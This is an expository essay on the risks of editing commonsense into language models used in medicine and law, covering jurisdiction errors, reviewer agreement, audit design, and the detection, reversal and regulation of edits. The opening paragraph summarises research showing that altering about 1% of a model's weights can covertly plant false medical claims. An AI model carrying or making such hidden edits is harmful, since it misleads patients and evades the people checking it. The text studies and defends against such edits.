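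Someone could also edit a medical model maliciously. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) showed in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* that changing about 1% of a model's weights can plant a false medical claim. They tested 1,025 such claims, and the model repeated them when the researchers reworded the question. Its general performance looked normal, but the researchers measured this by how well the model predicts ordinary text, which may not reveal the kind of lost medical answers that Chen and colleagues found.

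A slanted edit about disclosure would be even harder to notice. A pharmacist can check a false dose against a reference work, but "the doctor tells the family first" sounds like ordinary advice and is true of many hospitals. None of these medical studies edited a norm like this.

### Whether anyone has measured harm to patients

No published study appears to have measured whether a commonsense edit harmed a patient. The medical editing studies score models on exam questions, cancer staging and chat tasks, and Bergamaschi and colleagues score agreement with guidelines. These results give reason to expect that a bad edit could hurt someone, but they don't measure injuries, distress or deaths.

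Changing the quality of a model's answers doesn't always change patients' health. Bergamaschi and colleagues describe a randomised trial in primary care in which an AI assistant improved doctors' treatment plans but did not significantly reduce the number of treatments that failed within 14 days. Worse answers don't always harm patients either, because a doctor may ignore bad advice or a patient may recover anyway.

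Harm from a disclosure edit would be especially easy to miss. A patient who never learns her diagnosis can't complain that someone hid it, and her records may show that she received the right treatment. Researchers could instead ask patients whether they learned as much as they wanted. *Conspiracy of Silence in Head and Neck Cancer Diagnosis* cites a study in which 30% of patients reported that their doctor hadn't given them the diagnosis the way they preferred. These patients were less satisfied with the information they received, though no worse off on other measures of well-being. A trial could compare how often this happens to patients whose doctors use an edited model and to patients whose doctors use the original version.

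## Edited commonsense in law

Court cases depend partly on questions that can't be settled by looking up a statute, such as whether a driver was careless or a witness is believable. People answer these from their own sense of what is obvious, so edited commonsense could be dangerous in law as well as in medicine, even though lawyers can look up much of what they need to know.

### Where courts rely on ordinary judgement

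A legislature can set a specific rule, such as California's 21-day deadline for landlords to return a tenant's deposit, but it can't list every careless thing a person might do. In a negligence case, the judge or jury instead considers whether the defendant was as careful as a reasonable person would have been. The reasonable person is hypothetical, so they have to imagine what such a person would notice, fear and do.

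Judgments about consent and threats also depend on commonsense. When a man says he believed that a woman had agreed to sex, courts in many places consider whether his belief was reasonable. "I know where you live" might be a threat from a debt collector but a joke from a friend. Jurors also judge witnesses by how they think people naturally behave, so they may doubt someone who waited a month to report an attack or who won't look the lawyer in the eye.

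An edit could improve some of these judgements. Many victims report an attack late or never, so the belief that real victims go straight to the police is false everywhere, and removing it would improve a model. But in some communities, people look down to show respect for someone in authority. If a developer edited a model to rate "an honest person looks you in the eye" as more plausible, it would be more likely to misjudge witnesses from those communities.

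Legal rules also differ between places, but people can look them up. *CrossLex* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 16-year-old who buys a paid online membership. In China the contract may depend on the guardian's approval. In California the teenager may be able to cancel it, and in Germany it may need a legal representative's consent, before or after the purchase. Such a question usually has one right answer once the place and date are known, whereas a question about what a reasonable person would do often has several.

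### The car chase in *Scott v. Harris*

In 2007 the US Supreme Court decided *Scott v. Harris*, a case about a police officer who had deliberately rammed a fleeing driver's car. After watching a police car's video of the chase, eight of the nine justices concluded that "no reasonable juror" could find that the danger from the driver didn't justify deadly force. The ninth watched the same video and disagreed. The majority's wording matters because an American judge can decide a case without a jury if no reasonable juror could find for the other side.

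Kahan, Hoffman and Braman (2009), in *Whose Eyes Are You Going to Believe?*, showed the video to about 1,350 Americans. Most agreed with the Court, but a substantial minority did not. Kahan and colleagues found that how dangerous the driver seemed depended heavily on the viewer's cultural worldview. Black viewers, people with low incomes, and liberals tended to be more sympathetic to the driver. According to a lawyer who had worked on the case, writing in *"Whose Eyes Are You Going to Believe," And Whose Version of the Fourth Amendment?*, they concluded that the Court had privileged "a conservative white male view of the case".

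A minority view can matter a great deal in a jury room. Suppose that 20% of people would side with the driver. The chance that twelve people picked at random include at least one of them is

1 − 0.8¹² ≈ 0.93

So about 93% of such juries would contain someone who disagreed with the Court. If a developer edited a model until it gave the majority's view almost every time, a lawyer using it to predict a jury's reaction might wrongly conclude that the driver had no chance and advise him to settle for very little.

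Kahan and colleagues think the ruling against the driver might be defensible, but they object to the Court's insistence that only one view of the video was reasonable. They call this bias "cognitive illiberalism", the failure to recognise that people's perceptions of danger are connected to their ideas of a good society. A model could make the same mistake if it said that any reasonable person would find the chase very dangerous, when the survey only shows that most people would.

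The study shows that a judgement can seem obvious to eight Supreme Court justices while many of their fellow citizens reject it. It used one video in one country, so it can't show how often people disagree like this.

### Shared intuitions about law

People in different countries do agree about some features of law. In *Are There Cross-Cultural Legal Principles?* (2021), Hannikainen, Tobia and colleagues questioned 3,054 people in 11 countries about laws that break basic principles of procedure, such as retrospective laws, which apply to things people did before the laws existed, and laws that nobody can understand.

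Hannikainen and colleagues found that participants across cultures and languages tended to say that such laws could not exist, yet also tended to say that there are such laws. People may have an ideal of law in mind when asked whether such laws could exist, and actual governments in mind when asked whether there are any.

This agreement is about very general principles, and the content of laws still varies widely. It also doesn't make the shared intuition safe to write into a model. Legislatures sometimes pass retrospective tax laws, so a model edited to say that no law can apply to the past would give a taxpayer bad advice that people in all 11 countries might find plausible.

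### Two tenants with broken heating

Suppose a developer edits a model to include the rule that a tenant may withhold rent if the heating fails. Many people would find this obvious, because they don't expect to pay for something they aren't getting. Two tenants with broken boilers, one in Boston and one in Manchester, then ask the model what to do. The Boston tenant pays $2,000 a month and the Manchester tenant pays £2,000, and each stops paying for four months.

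In Boston, the advice is roughly right. Under the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 8A*, a tenant facing eviction for unpaid rent can use bad conditions in the home as a defence. MassLegalHelp, a legal information site, says that all rental housing in the state must have heat and that landlords may not evict tenants for withholding rent over bad conditions. Even MassLandlords' *What Are the Massachusetts Heat Laws?*, written for landlords, warns that a heating failure immediately breaks the state's sanitary code and that tenants might withhold rent.

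But the defence works only if the landlord knew about the problem before the tenant fell behind, so a tenant who stops paying first and complains later may lose it. It also fails if the landlord shows that the tenant caused the damage, or that nobody can repair it without emptying the home.

Withholding rent doesn't cancel the debt either. Suppose the court decides that the Boston flat was worth only $1,200 a month without heating. The tenant, who has withheld $8,000, can deduct $800 for each of the four months, or $3,200, and still owes $4,800. If the tenant pays this, plus interest and costs, within a week of receiving the court's written notice, the landlord can't evict them. A tenant who has already spent the money may lose the home. MassLegalHelp therefore recommends putting the withheld rent in a bank, documenting the problem and notifying the landlord by letter.

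In Manchester, a tenant who followed the same advice could lose their home much more easily. The UK government's *Guide to renting* says landlords in England must repair boilers and other heating equipment, but tenants should keep paying rent while they wait. If the landlord does nothing, the tenant should contact the local council. *Withholding rent for repairs*, by the housing charity Shelter, calls the situation unfair but warns that a landlord can take steps to evict a tenant who stops paying, even if the boiler is broken.

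The Manchester tenant now owes £8,000. According to Manchester City Council, once a tenant who pays monthly owes more than three months' rent, the landlord can give four weeks' notice and apply to a court under Ground 8. If the tenant still owes that much at the hearing, the court must let the landlord take the home back. A tenant who kept the money could pay enough before the hearing to stop Ground 8, but the landlord can use other grounds for smaller debts, where the court has a choice. An English tenant may also be able to claim compensation for the broken heating and set it against the debt. That argument is best made with a lawyer's help, and it does not give the tenant permission to stop paying rent.

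The opposite edit, "tenants must keep paying rent while they wait for repairs", would suit the Manchester tenant but deprive the Boston tenant of a legal way to pressure the landlord. Losing that option is probably less harmful than being evicted, so a model that doesn't know where the tenant lives should advise them to keep paying until they have checked the local rules.

ConKE's generalisation step could spread the mistake. GPT-4o might replace "tenant" with "customer" and "heating" with "any service", then produce new examples about gyms, phone contracts and mortgages. A homeowner who followed the mortgage example and stopped paying because the boiler had broken would be in serious trouble in both countries.

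### Models that assume the wrong country

Both tenants would probably write in English, so the language wouldn't show whose law applies. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, gave seven models 60 short prompts on topics such as taxes, labour protections and pensions. None of the prompts named a country. Each was run in English and Chinese under three system prompts, which produced 2,520 answers.

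When the system prompt required a single answer, the models used American rules for 74.5% of the English prompts and Chinese rules for 53.3% of the Chinese ones. Without that instruction, they were more careful. The four models from American companies used American rules for only 29% of the English prompts, and in most other cases compared several countries or gave a general answer. A company that tells its chatbot to be brief and decisive may therefore make this problem worse.

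Wang and Suresh used phrases like "unemployment insurance and its coverage" as prompts, and a real question would often contain more clues to the user's country, such as a sum in pounds. They also didn't study whether users followed the wrong advice. But the models they tested were unedited. If a developer adds an American rule without labelling it as American, the model could become more likely to give that rule to someone in Manchester.

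Models answer legal questions much better when the question names the place. Yang and colleagues tested models on 55 legal issues in China, California and Germany. When the question named one of the three, GPT-5.6 chose the right conclusion 99.6% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so every time. But when the models had to match several conclusions to the right places, GPT-5.6 matched them all correctly only 44% of the time and Gemini 41%, compared with 87% for Claude Opus 4.8.

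Both results need some caution because the researchers kept only questions that three other models, including GPT-5.5, had all answered correctly. This makes the near-perfect scores less impressive. It also makes the low scores puzzling, because GPT-5.6 failed most of the matching questions even though its predecessor had answered them correctly. Part of the gap may come from the answer format or the scoring.

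A model can also get local law wrong even when the question gives the location. In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) turned 100 requests for legal advice on Reddit into short scenarios and set each one in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. Lawyers checked whether three models from late 2024 had accurately summarised the laws they cited. They found errors in 45% of the answers for Los Angeles, 55% for London and 61% for Sydney. Some errors were as minor as a wrong subsection, but serious errors followed the same order, at 24%, 37% and 46%. Housing was the worst topic, and the models made a mistake all 32 times they cited the main tenancy law for Sydney.

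Newer models surely do better, but the order still suggests a risk for editing. Curran and colleagues suspect that models know less about smaller jurisdictions because fewer people write about their laws. If so, developers are least likely to notice a bad correction in the places that most need corrections.

### Editing the law itself

Models need a way to keep up with new laws. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) tested models on statutes that changed after their training. Without outside sources, ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right outcome about 40% of the time and never gave correct legal reasoning. Many of the questions had only two possible answers, so guessing would have done about as well. The models' answers rarely expressed uncertainty and usually applied the old law with confidence.

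Wang, Su and colleagues (2024), in *LeKUBE*, tried to put new laws into models by editing and other methods. They hired law students to invent changes to 180 articles of China's Criminal Law and Civil Code, along with a short case for each whose answer depended on the change. These are the results for Baichuan2, a Chinese model with 13 billion weights:

| Method | Recites the new article exactly | Names the article from its text | Answers the case correctly |
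|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 1% | 51% | 42% |
| ROME | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Self-Edit | 100% | 1% | 47% |
| Fine-tuning | 77% | 41% | 44% |
| Retrieved text in the prompt | 7% | 87% | 45% |
| The right article in the prompt | 32% | 99% | 64% |

Self-Edit trains a model on the new article and on questions and answers the model has written about it. Afterwards, Baichuan2 could recite every new article perfectly but was barely better at deciding cases, so testing recitation alone would have missed this weakness. ROME damaged the model so badly that it stopped following instructions.

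ROME's result probably exaggerates the danger of editing commonsense, because the new articles averaged 124 Chinese characters and ROME was built for short facts. A sentence about rent and heating is much closer to what it can handle. However, *WikiBigEdit* (2025) found that the accuracy of ROME and MEMIT fell to almost zero within 250 updates to general knowledge, and a legislature can easily change more provisions than that in a year.

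Legal updates are also harder than an edit about a president because a new law often leaves the old one in force for earlier events, so the model needs both. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) gives an example from China, where the Civil Code lets the children of a dead brother or sister inherit in their parent's place, which the earlier Succession Law did not. A lawyer handling an old estate may still need the earlier rule. In England, the arrears threshold for eviction under Ground 8 also changed, rising from two months' rent to three on 1 May 2026, according to Shelter's *What the Renters' Rights Act means for rent arrears evictions*.

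*NitiBench+* (2026) measured how using the wrong version of the law affects models' answers in Thai cases. Where lawmakers had since repealed the relevant law, 13 models' answers matched the court's 58.4% of the time when the models had the law then in force, and 53.9% when they had the current text. Where an amendment had changed only the wording, using the current text did not reduce agreement with the court. Overwriting a model's old answer would therefore make it worse at cases about the past whenever the rule itself had changed.

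No published study appears to have edited commonsense into a model and then tested the model on legal work. The closest is probably *AUTOLAW* (2025), which made edits that pair a legal scenario with the expected answer. Existing evidence suggests that an edit that doesn't specify a place would likely mislead some users, since models already tend to assume a country when they have to give one answer. The evidence doesn't show how often this would happen, or whether a lawyer would catch the mistake. There is even less evidence on the reasonable person standard. Kahan and colleagues studied people watching a video, and nobody has tested whether an edit about danger, consent or honesty changes how a model assesses a case.

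### When the law needs one answer

Someone could object that it is strange to worry about favouring one view in law, because a court has to decide who wins. A legal system couldn't work if every tenant followed whichever rule their own community thought fair.

For written rules, the developer should favour the rule in force and make the edit conditional on the place and date. A tenant in Manchester may sincerely believe that nobody owes rent for a freezing flat, and most of the neighbours may agree, but a model that presented this belief as being as valid as the law would make the tenant's eviction more likely. If courts disagree about what a rule means, the model's answer should include that disagreement, because the law isn't settled yet.

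The objection is much weaker when the rule calls for ordinary judgement. A court still has to reach one verdict on whether someone acted reasonably, but only after hearing both sides, and another jury may decide a similar case differently. A model usually gives its answer much earlier, perhaps to someone deciding whether to sue. If it presents the majority's view as the only reasonable one, that person may give up before a jury hears the case.

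A model can preserve disagreement without treating every view as an acceptable legal standard. Some people still believe that a wife consents to sex by marrying. A model should be able to report this belief, because a lawyer may need to prepare for jurors who hold it, but the model should never use it to decide whether a woman consented.

American courts have to follow *Scott v. Harris*, so a model's explanation of the law on ramming a fleeing car should include what the Supreme Court held. When a lawyer asks how jurors might see a different chase, the answer should be that many would side with the police and others would not. An edit that makes "a driver who flees the police puts everyone in danger" more plausible might do little harm to the explanation of the law, but it could easily make the answer about jurors worse.

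## Expert review and audits of edited models

Zhang and colleagues suggest expert checks for bias and regular audits to guard against edits that favour one view. Either could reduce harm in a hospital or a law office, but how much depends on who checks the model and which answers they check.

### What ConKE's reviewers saw

ConKE reports results for only one human check, which was small. Zhang and colleagues sampled 200 of the models' answers and had two graduate students judge only those that VERA, the plausibility verifier, had already passed. The students' ratings improved after editing, as VERA's did, which Zhang and colleagues took as evidence that VERA is reliable.

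The students' check supports only half of that conclusion, because it covered VERA's approvals but not its rejections. Suppose the models give 1,000 answers about everyday life. VERA passes 600 and rejects 400, and 80 of the rejected answers are correct local customs, such as bringing cash to a wedding in Japan. Reviewers who sample 200 of the passed answers will see none of those 80, and they would still see none if they read all 600. If they instead sampled 100 passed and 100 rejected answers, they would see about 20 of the wrongly rejected customs for the same amount of work.

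The students were also more generous than VERA overall. VERA may reject many answers that people would accept, but the review left those answers out, so it cannot show whether this happens.

The audits are still only a proposal. The paper, which has no appendix, reports neither audit results nor how often the two students agreed. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) first released the work as *ConceptEdit*, they wrote that they saw no ethical concerns. They later added the warning about healthcare and law but did not change the human evaluation.

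### Agreement beyond chance

Researchers often defend a review by showing that the reviewers agreed. The raw percentage can mislead, because two people who accept nearly everything will agree most of the time whether or not they read carefully. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when two reviewers always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would predict. Suppose two reviewers judge 100 answers from an edited model:

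| | Second reviewer accepts | Second reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer accepts | 80 | 10 |
| First reviewer rejects | 5 | 5 |

They agree on 85 answers, so observed agreement is 0.85. The first reviewer accepts 90% of the answers and the second 85%. If they gave out verdicts at random at these rates, both would accept 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765 of the answers and both would reject 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.015. Chance agreement is therefore 0.78, and

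κ = (0.85 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78) ≈ 0.32

The two reviewers both accepted 80 of the 100 answers, both rejected five, and disagreed on the other 15. For a safety review, this disagreement matters more than the 80 acceptances.

Real reviews also show a gap between raw agreement and kappa, which adjusts for agreement expected by chance. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians who marked AI answers as correct or incorrect agreed 80 to 89% of the time, but kappa was only 0.56 to 0.66. Kappa can also understate agreement when almost all the verdicts are the same. *Think Like a Doctor* (2026) reports a kappa of −0.06 among three physicians despite substantial raw agreement. One of them, a specialist in digestive diseases, declined to pick a winner in 22 of 41 comparisons, mostly on cases outside that specialty. A review should therefore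 publish the full table of verdicts along with kappa.

Neither number measures whether the reviewers are right. Suppose that 20 of the 100 answers describe Japanese customs correctly, and that two reviewers who grew up in Ohio reject all 20 and accept the other 80. Their kappa is 1, even though they are wrong about all 20. Now add a reviewer from Osaka who correctly accepts all 100 answers. She agrees with each of the others on 80 answers, but because she accepts everything, the agreement expected by chance is also 80%, so her kappa with each of them is 0. A project that dropped raters for disagreeing with the rest would drop the only one who judged the customs correctly.

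Specialists with the same training can also overlook the same things. In *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026), five experts scored treatment advice and diagnoses. The reliability of their combined scores, where 1 is perfect, was 0.93 for traditional Chinese diagnoses and 0.94 for Western ones. Both are excellent, but they do not measure which kind of diagnosis better explains a patient's illness.

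### How often doctors agree

Doctors often disagree about whether an AI's answer is good enough. HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, is a large set of health conversations with criteria for grading the replies. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of its judgements, made by 186 physicians, on whether a reply met a particular criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of the 29,511 cases.

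In its own analysis, OpenAI put agreement between physicians at 55 to 75%, probably because its measure gives rejections as much weight as acceptances. The agreement looks weaker still when measured by kappa. The physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met, and two people guessing at that rate would agree about 65% of the time, so kappa is roughly 0.36, not much higher than for the two imaginary reviewers above.

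Hardly any of the variation in verdicts comes from some doctors being stricter than others. The physician's identity accounted for only 2.4% of it and the choice of criterion for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case or on chance. Some doctors may also judge the same case differently the second time. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who looked at the same borderline biopsy twice gave the same diagnosis only 53% of the time.

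Missing information made disagreement more likely. Physicians split in 28% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13% where nothing was uncertain and 13% where the medicine itself was uncertain. This matters for edits because the missing detail is often the place. If a question about telling a patient bad news doesn't mention a country, each doctor may picture their own hospital. Naming the setting might prevent some disagreements, but probably not most, since missing information explained only about 3% of the variation.

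Borgohain and Mariathas didn't compare physicians by country or culture, so we can't tell from their results how much of the disagreement is cultural. Only two graders reviewed 94% of the cases, so when they disagreed, we can't tell which of them held the minority view.

HealthBench is becoming less useful for ranking models. *InclusionMed* (2026) left it out of its index because leading models' scores had become too similar. Doctors still disagree about newer systems, though. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026), two clinicians scored AI tools for emergency patients on a six-point scale. They gave the same score 48.7% of the time and came within one point of each other 88.8% of the time. On how safe the advice was, they gave the same score in only 37.5% of cases.

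One expert's approval is weak evidence that an edit is sound, because a second expert might well have rejected it. More reviewers help catch careless mistakes, but if they disagree because their patients want different things, a majority vote would hide the difference that the review should preserve.

### Choosing reviewers

The choice of reviewers can change how many problems a review finds. Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases*, had several groups look for bias in answers from Med-PaLM 2, an older medical model from Google. On a shared set of 240 questions, physicians reported bias in 7.8% of answers and health equity experts, who study unfair differences in health between groups, in 22.0%. But on the researchers' larger set of questions designed to provoke bias, the rates were similar, at 14.1% for physicians and 12.6% for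 the equity experts.

Equity experts made nearly three times as many reports as physicians on one set, but about the same number on another. The equity experts may have flagged harmless answers, so the higher number isn't necessarily right. But a hospital that asked only physicians wouldn't know about the additional concerns, so it couldn't discuss them.

People affected by a model's answers can contribute before anyone tests it. For *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025), a project on health chatbots in India, researchers asked community partners when a chatbot might mislead people and which red flags to look for in its answers. This lets the community help decide what counts as a failure, instead of only grading answers against criteria set by others.

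| Reviewers | What they can judge well | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Medical or legal experts | whether an answer is true, safe or lawful | customs they have never encountered, and what patients or clients want |
| Members of the affected community | what people there do and expect | factual mistakes that the community shares |
| Both, with separate questions | the facts and the custom | minorities within the community, if too few people take part |

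It is best to have both experts and patients review an edited model, but only if they answer different questions. Experts should decide whether a claim about venom is true, and patients should describe what they want to hear. If everyone votes on whether an answer is good, people who believe that sleep cures snakebite could outvote a toxicologist, and oncologists could outvote a patient on how much patients want to know.

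Reviewers should also give their own opinion, not just guess at the majority's. In the survey that Nguyen and colleagues used, 89% of raters agreed that an accountant is good at mathematics and logic, but all the raters expected most people to agree. If the survey had asked only what most people think, it would have missed the raters who disagreed.

### An audit, step by step

Even good reviewers can miss damage if they look only at the edited answers, because an edit may spoil the answer to a seemingly unrelated question. An audit tests the model more widely. Ready-made tests are unlikely to be enough, at least for patients, so a hospital would have to write much of its own audit. *InclusionMed* started from 388 candidate tests, and the five in its first release all deal mainly with the work of health professionals or administrators.

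Suppose a company runs clinics in Toronto and London, and someone wants to edit its chatbot to say that people in an emergency should call 911. This is right in Toronto. In London the usual number is 999, and 112 works too. An audit could go like this:

1. Log the edit. The entry should include the old answer, the edit target, where the target holds, who proposed it, what source they used, and the editing method and date. If the source is ATOMIC, whose entry about calling 911 has no country attached, the gap will be visible before anyone changes the model.
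2. Write the test questions and set a pass mark before editing. Some questions should mention Toronto, some London, and some no place at all. London needs separate questions for 999 and 112, because a model that has lost one of them can still pass a preservation test by giving the other.
3. Put every question to the unedited model several times, since its answers vary, and save the results. Then make the edit and repeat exactly the same questions.
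4. Have reviewers from both cities mark the answers without knowing which came from the edited model.
5. Report the results separately for each city and each group of patients.
6. Repeat the test after every later batch of edits, including the questions from earlier audits.
7. Keep a copy of the old model, so that the company can go back to it.

Pfohl and colleagues used a helpful format for the second step. They wrote pairs of questions that differ in one detail, such as the patient's identity or location, and asked raters to compare the answers. Here the answer should change between Toronto and London but not when only the patient's ethnicity changes.

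Asking the same questions before and after an edit shows which answers the edit made wrong. If the unedited model gets 282 of 300 London questions right and the edited model gets 276, the edit may have spoiled six answers and corrected none, or spoiled 20 and corrected 14. The totals are the same, but in the second case 20 kinds of question no longer get a safe answer.

It also helps to record why an answer failed. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical test built with physicians, has a separate category for replies that don't fit local guidelines, regulations or access to care. If an auditor counts these replies together with badly written ones, a pattern of advice suited to another country could look like a general drop in quality.

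The audit has to be repeated because a later edit can undo an earlier one. *ConceptEdit* lists this as a limitation, along with the risk that an edit spreads through related concepts in ways that are hard to detect. A clean audit is therefore poor evidence about the same model after another thousand edits.

### How many questions are enough

A test with no failures doesn't prove that failures are rare. If the true failure rate is p and the questions are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n questions is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, statisticians usually set this chance to 5%:

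(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 300 this gives p ≈ 0.0099, so after 300 questions without a failure, the true failure rate could still be almost 1%, or about 10,000 bad answers in a million. The upper limit is approximately 3/n when there are no failures. If the auditor finds one failure in the 300, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

This applies to each group separately. If the 300 questions cover ten groups equally, each group has only 30, and finding no failures in a group is still consistent with a 9.5% failure rate there. Reaching the 1% limit for every group takes about 3,000 questions in total. In a legal audit, the groups would include places, because 300 answers without a failure about tenants in Massachusetts would not show how the model performs on questions about tenants in Manchester.

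An auditor who tests ten groups is more likely to miss a problem in at least one of them than an auditor who tests only one. If the true failure rate is 1% in every group and the auditor asks about 300 questions per group, the chance that at least one group shows no failures is about 40%. Reducing that chance to about 5% takes roughly 530 questions per group.

These calculations assume that the questions resemble what people ask. Three hundred rewordings of "What number do I call?" are closer to one question than to 300. The calculations also assume that reviewers make no mistakes, which is hard to believe given the HealthBench results. If the true failure rate is 1% and a reviewer wrongly fails 5% of good answers, 300 answers would produce about three real failures and 15 false alarms. The auditor can avoid this problem for an emergency number by looking up the right answer. Judging answers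 about a norm takes several reviewers per answer, and the auditor should publish how they split, because a claim that fewer than 1% of answers about bad news are unacceptable would be more precise than the doctors' own judgements.

A company that sells a medical chatbot to hospitals could afford this review, though it would be expensive for a small clinic. Ten groups with 530 questions each, two versions of the model and two reviewers per answer make 21,200 judgements. At one minute each, these would take about 350 hours and cost about $4,200 at $12 an hour, or $53,000 at $150 an hour for specialists.

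### Finding edits that nobody logged

An auditor can't test an edit without knowing about it. A hospital might download a model that someone else has edited, or lose track of its own changes. Researchers have therefore tried to detect edits by examining only the model.

*Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) trained simple classifiers on a model's hidden states and output probabilities that reliably distinguished edited facts from unedited ones, even with little training data. But someone must supply a list of facts to check, and *Position* (2025) warns that detection works poorly for some editing methods, especially when the facts differ from those in the training data. The best option for a customer who can use a model only through an app is to save a set of questions and ask them again regularly.

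*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* tests a way to recover an inserted answer directly from the edited weights. The researchers gave the model a fixed, meaningless input and trained the unedited weights until the model produced the inserted answer for each of 600 known edits. They then tested it on new edits. For edits made with ROME, it produced the right answer 91 to 99% of the time, depending on the model. For MEMIT, the rate was 91% on Qwen2.5 but 66% on Mistral, and for AlphaEdit it was below 3%. AlphaEdit, the newer method, does less damage to a model's other answers, but its edits are much harder to recover this way.

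Each of these models contained a single edit, and the result was only the inserted answer, such as "Belgium", without the person or thing it was about. An auditor who suspected that a model had been edited with ConKE's 160,000 triples would learn much less.

### Undoing an edit

The same researchers found a way to remove an edit without knowing what it was. Any weight matrix W can be written as a sum of simple matrices, each a column u multiplied by a row vᵀ, in order of strength σ:

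W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

A ROME edit appears mostly in the first few terms, because it has to be strong to override the old answer. Deleting up to 15 of these terms restored the model's original next word for 94% of edits in GPT-2 XL, 80% in GPT-J and Llama 3, and 63% in Qwen2.5. After 1,000 simultaneous MEMIT edits, the best restoration rates were between 47% and 67%, even with many more terms deleted.

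Removing the new answer was easier than restoring the old one. One edit had changed the model's answer about the singer Doug Paisley's citizenship from Canada to Belgium. After the edit was reversed, the model answered the United States instead of Canada. If the same happened with an edit about a custom, the developer might remove a slanted answer without recovering the local one it had replaced.

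For a question with several valid answers, undoing an edit should also restore the model's original probabilities, including those of the less likely answers. The researchers measured the distance from the original probabilities, where 0 means no difference. It fell from 10.1 to 0.6 in Llama 3 and from 9.0 to 1.5 in Qwen2.5. However, these were factual edits, and nobody has checked whether the commonsense answer "chopsticks" would return to its original probability.

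Deleting the strongest terms removes good edits along with bad ones. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, tried to undo 50 of 100 edits and keep the other 50. Instead of deleting whole terms, they trained the software to shrink the individual numbers within them that mattered most for the unwanted edits. These are some of their results on CounterFact:

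| Model and editing method | Unwanted edits: original answer restored | Other edits: answer kept |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, ROME | 84% | 90% |
| Llama 3 8B, ROME | 76% | 84% |
| Llama 3 8B, MEMIT | 59% | 55% |

With MEMIT on Llama 3, the method lost almost half of the edits it was supposed to keep. Simply editing the unwanted facts back also restored 59% of them, but kept 77% of the other edits. The developer would also need to know which edits to undo, and Jiang and colleagues assume that a detector has already found them.

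A developer can undo a prompt-based edit by deleting the text, but undoing it is harder for an outsider who can't see the prompt. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) found that adding further instructions restored the old answers only partly and inconsistently.

A backup works much better than any of this. A developer with the original weights and a complete log can reload the old model and repeat only the edits worth keeping. This restores the old answers exactly and takes little more than disk space and a few hours of computing.

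### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has specific rules for modified systems, but most apply only to "high-risk" uses. These include AI that helps judges research and interpret facts and law, AI that decides which emergency patients need care first, and AI in medical devices that an outside body has to assess. A chatbot that gives tenants general information about rent usually isn't covered.

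Under the EU AI Act, a provider must assess a high-risk system before putting it on the market, and again after a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a change that the provider didn't plan for in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance with the Act or changes its intended purpose. The definition doesn't depend on how many weights change. Correcting one drug dose probably wouldn't qualify, but adding thousands of unplanned commonsense edits to a system for judges might. Under Article 25, a hospital or court that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system takes on the provider's duties.

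Article 10 comes closest to addressing local customs. It requires training and test data to take account of the geographical, behavioural and functional setting in which people will use the system. A provider that tested an edited triage system only on American cases would have trouble showing that it met this requirement for a hospital in Lisbon.

As passed in 2024, the EU AI Act scheduled its high-risk rules to apply from 2 August 2026 to listed uses such as courts and emergency triage, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Providers can check the current consolidated text to see which dates apply.

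The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind most chatbots. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, someone who modifies such a model generally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used for the original training. A MEMIT edit uses a tiny fraction of that, even if it changes many answers.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI that counts as a medical device, but it has no authority over legal chatbots. Some software for doctors doesn't count as a device, for instance if it only makes recommendations and lets the doctor review the reasons for them. The manufacturer of a device that needs FDA clearance normally has to apply again before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness.

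Since 2022, US law has let manufacturers get changes approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's guidance recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

Neither the EU's rules nor the FDA's specifically require a developer to test whether an edit displaces other valid answers. A manufacturer could include that test in its change plan, with a pass mark for each group of patients. Once the FDA authorised the plan, an edit that failed the test would fall outside it.
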